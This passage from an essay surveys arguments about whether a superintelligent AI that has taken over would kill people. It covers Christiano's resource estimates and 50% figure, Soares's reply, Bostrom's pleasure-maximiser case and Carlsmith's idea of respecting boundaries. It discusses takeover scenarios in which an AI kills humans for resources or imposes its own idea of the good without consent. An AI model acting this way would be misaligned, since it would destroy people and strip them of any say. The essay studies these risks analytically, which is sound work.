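Häggström also admits that his defence partly assumes away an objection by supposing that an AI could keep a fixed goal. The objection is that a superintelligence would act morally, whatever goal it started with, if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. All three conditions are controversial, and Häggström is sceptical, calling the combination a "tall order".

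Even such a superintelligence might not spare people. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what could follow if the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. The AI might then turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement felt the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and using almost everything else for pleasure. An AI that was certain of its moral conclusion would not have to ask people to agree to either plan.

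### How much a slight concern would be worth

An AI would not need to adopt human morality to leave people alive. Even a slight concern for them might be enough, since leaving Earth its sunlight would barely reduce the energy available to a superintelligence.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would kill people because it could use their matter and energy, and because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. In a reply to the post, Christiano estimates that killing everyone would give an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion by about a month. Because the AI has so little at stake, he argues, the outcome depends on whether it has even a tiny preference for or against people's survival.

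A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods that most people think don't exist. Christiano knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI wouldn't care about its creators at all. Another participant adds that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person using few resources, so it wouldn't have to kill people to stop them building a rival.

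Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, rather than the 99% he thinks Soares's argument suggests. AIs at war with one another might need resources immediately, and a weak AI might kill people to win. An AI might also dislike people or be very impatient. Suppose it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the total value by about 0.4%, which is four billion times a trillionth of it. Someone who relies on slight concern therefore has to assume that the AI is patient as well as slightly kind.

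Soares responded that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved version of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste. Another commenter similarly argues that a preference that keeps people alive and well while the AI is weak may lead to something quite different once the AI can satisfy it exactly.

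Later in the exchange, someone asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, or enjoy having power over others. Christiano agreed that such an AI might care about people in ways they would hate, but he thought training gave AIs much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans.

Christiano's argument is a strong reply to anyone who is sure that an AI would kill everyone for their atoms, but it gives much less reason to expect that people would have lives they would choose. Without bargaining power, they would depend on the AI's idea of what was good for them. Even a generous gift from the AI would not be negotiation, because they could not refuse it.

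### Respecting people without sharing their goals

An AI that gave weight to people's right to refuse would behave differently. In an essay about being "nicer than Clippy" (the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that respecting others is a separate value from wanting what they want. He points out that someone whose only goal was to fill the universe with pleasure would have the same reason as a paperclip maker to take people apart, even though humans value pleasure. Nice agents, in his sense, give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and respect boundaries such as other people's bodies, homes and property.

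To separate the two values, he imagines people who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours might find this strange, but they have no more reason to fear them than to fear stamp collectors. The distinction gives four cases for AI.

| | Respects people's boundaries | Does not respect them |
|---|---|---|
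| **Wants what people want** | Offers help that they can refuse | Imposes what it considers best for them |
| **Wants paperclips** | Buys zinc from willing owners | Takes zinc whenever that yields more paperclips |

An AI in the left-hand column negotiates even when it could win by force. It could still be a maximal agent, because respecting boundaries would be part of its goal and it would pursue that goal as well as any agent could. But it would negotiate because of its values, which high intelligence alone does not supply. Carlsmith reports Yudkowsky's view that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith does not claim that many kinds of agent would come to share the ethic of respecting boundaries.

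Carlsmith adds that tolerance has practical benefits, since people who respect each other's boundaries waste less on conflict. Those benefits are greatest between agents of similar strength. He thinks AIs and people may be evenly matched enough for a while to make tolerance worthwhile for both. A far stronger AI would have less to gain from it, so it would have to value people's boundaries for their own sake.

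Respecting boundaries also requires some view of who owns what. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, and Carlsmith asks whether even wild animals have a right to their territory. In his story, the people who like paperclips are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they gradually grow rich through honest trade. Everyone else ends up with a safe home and more space than people have today, while most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they own.
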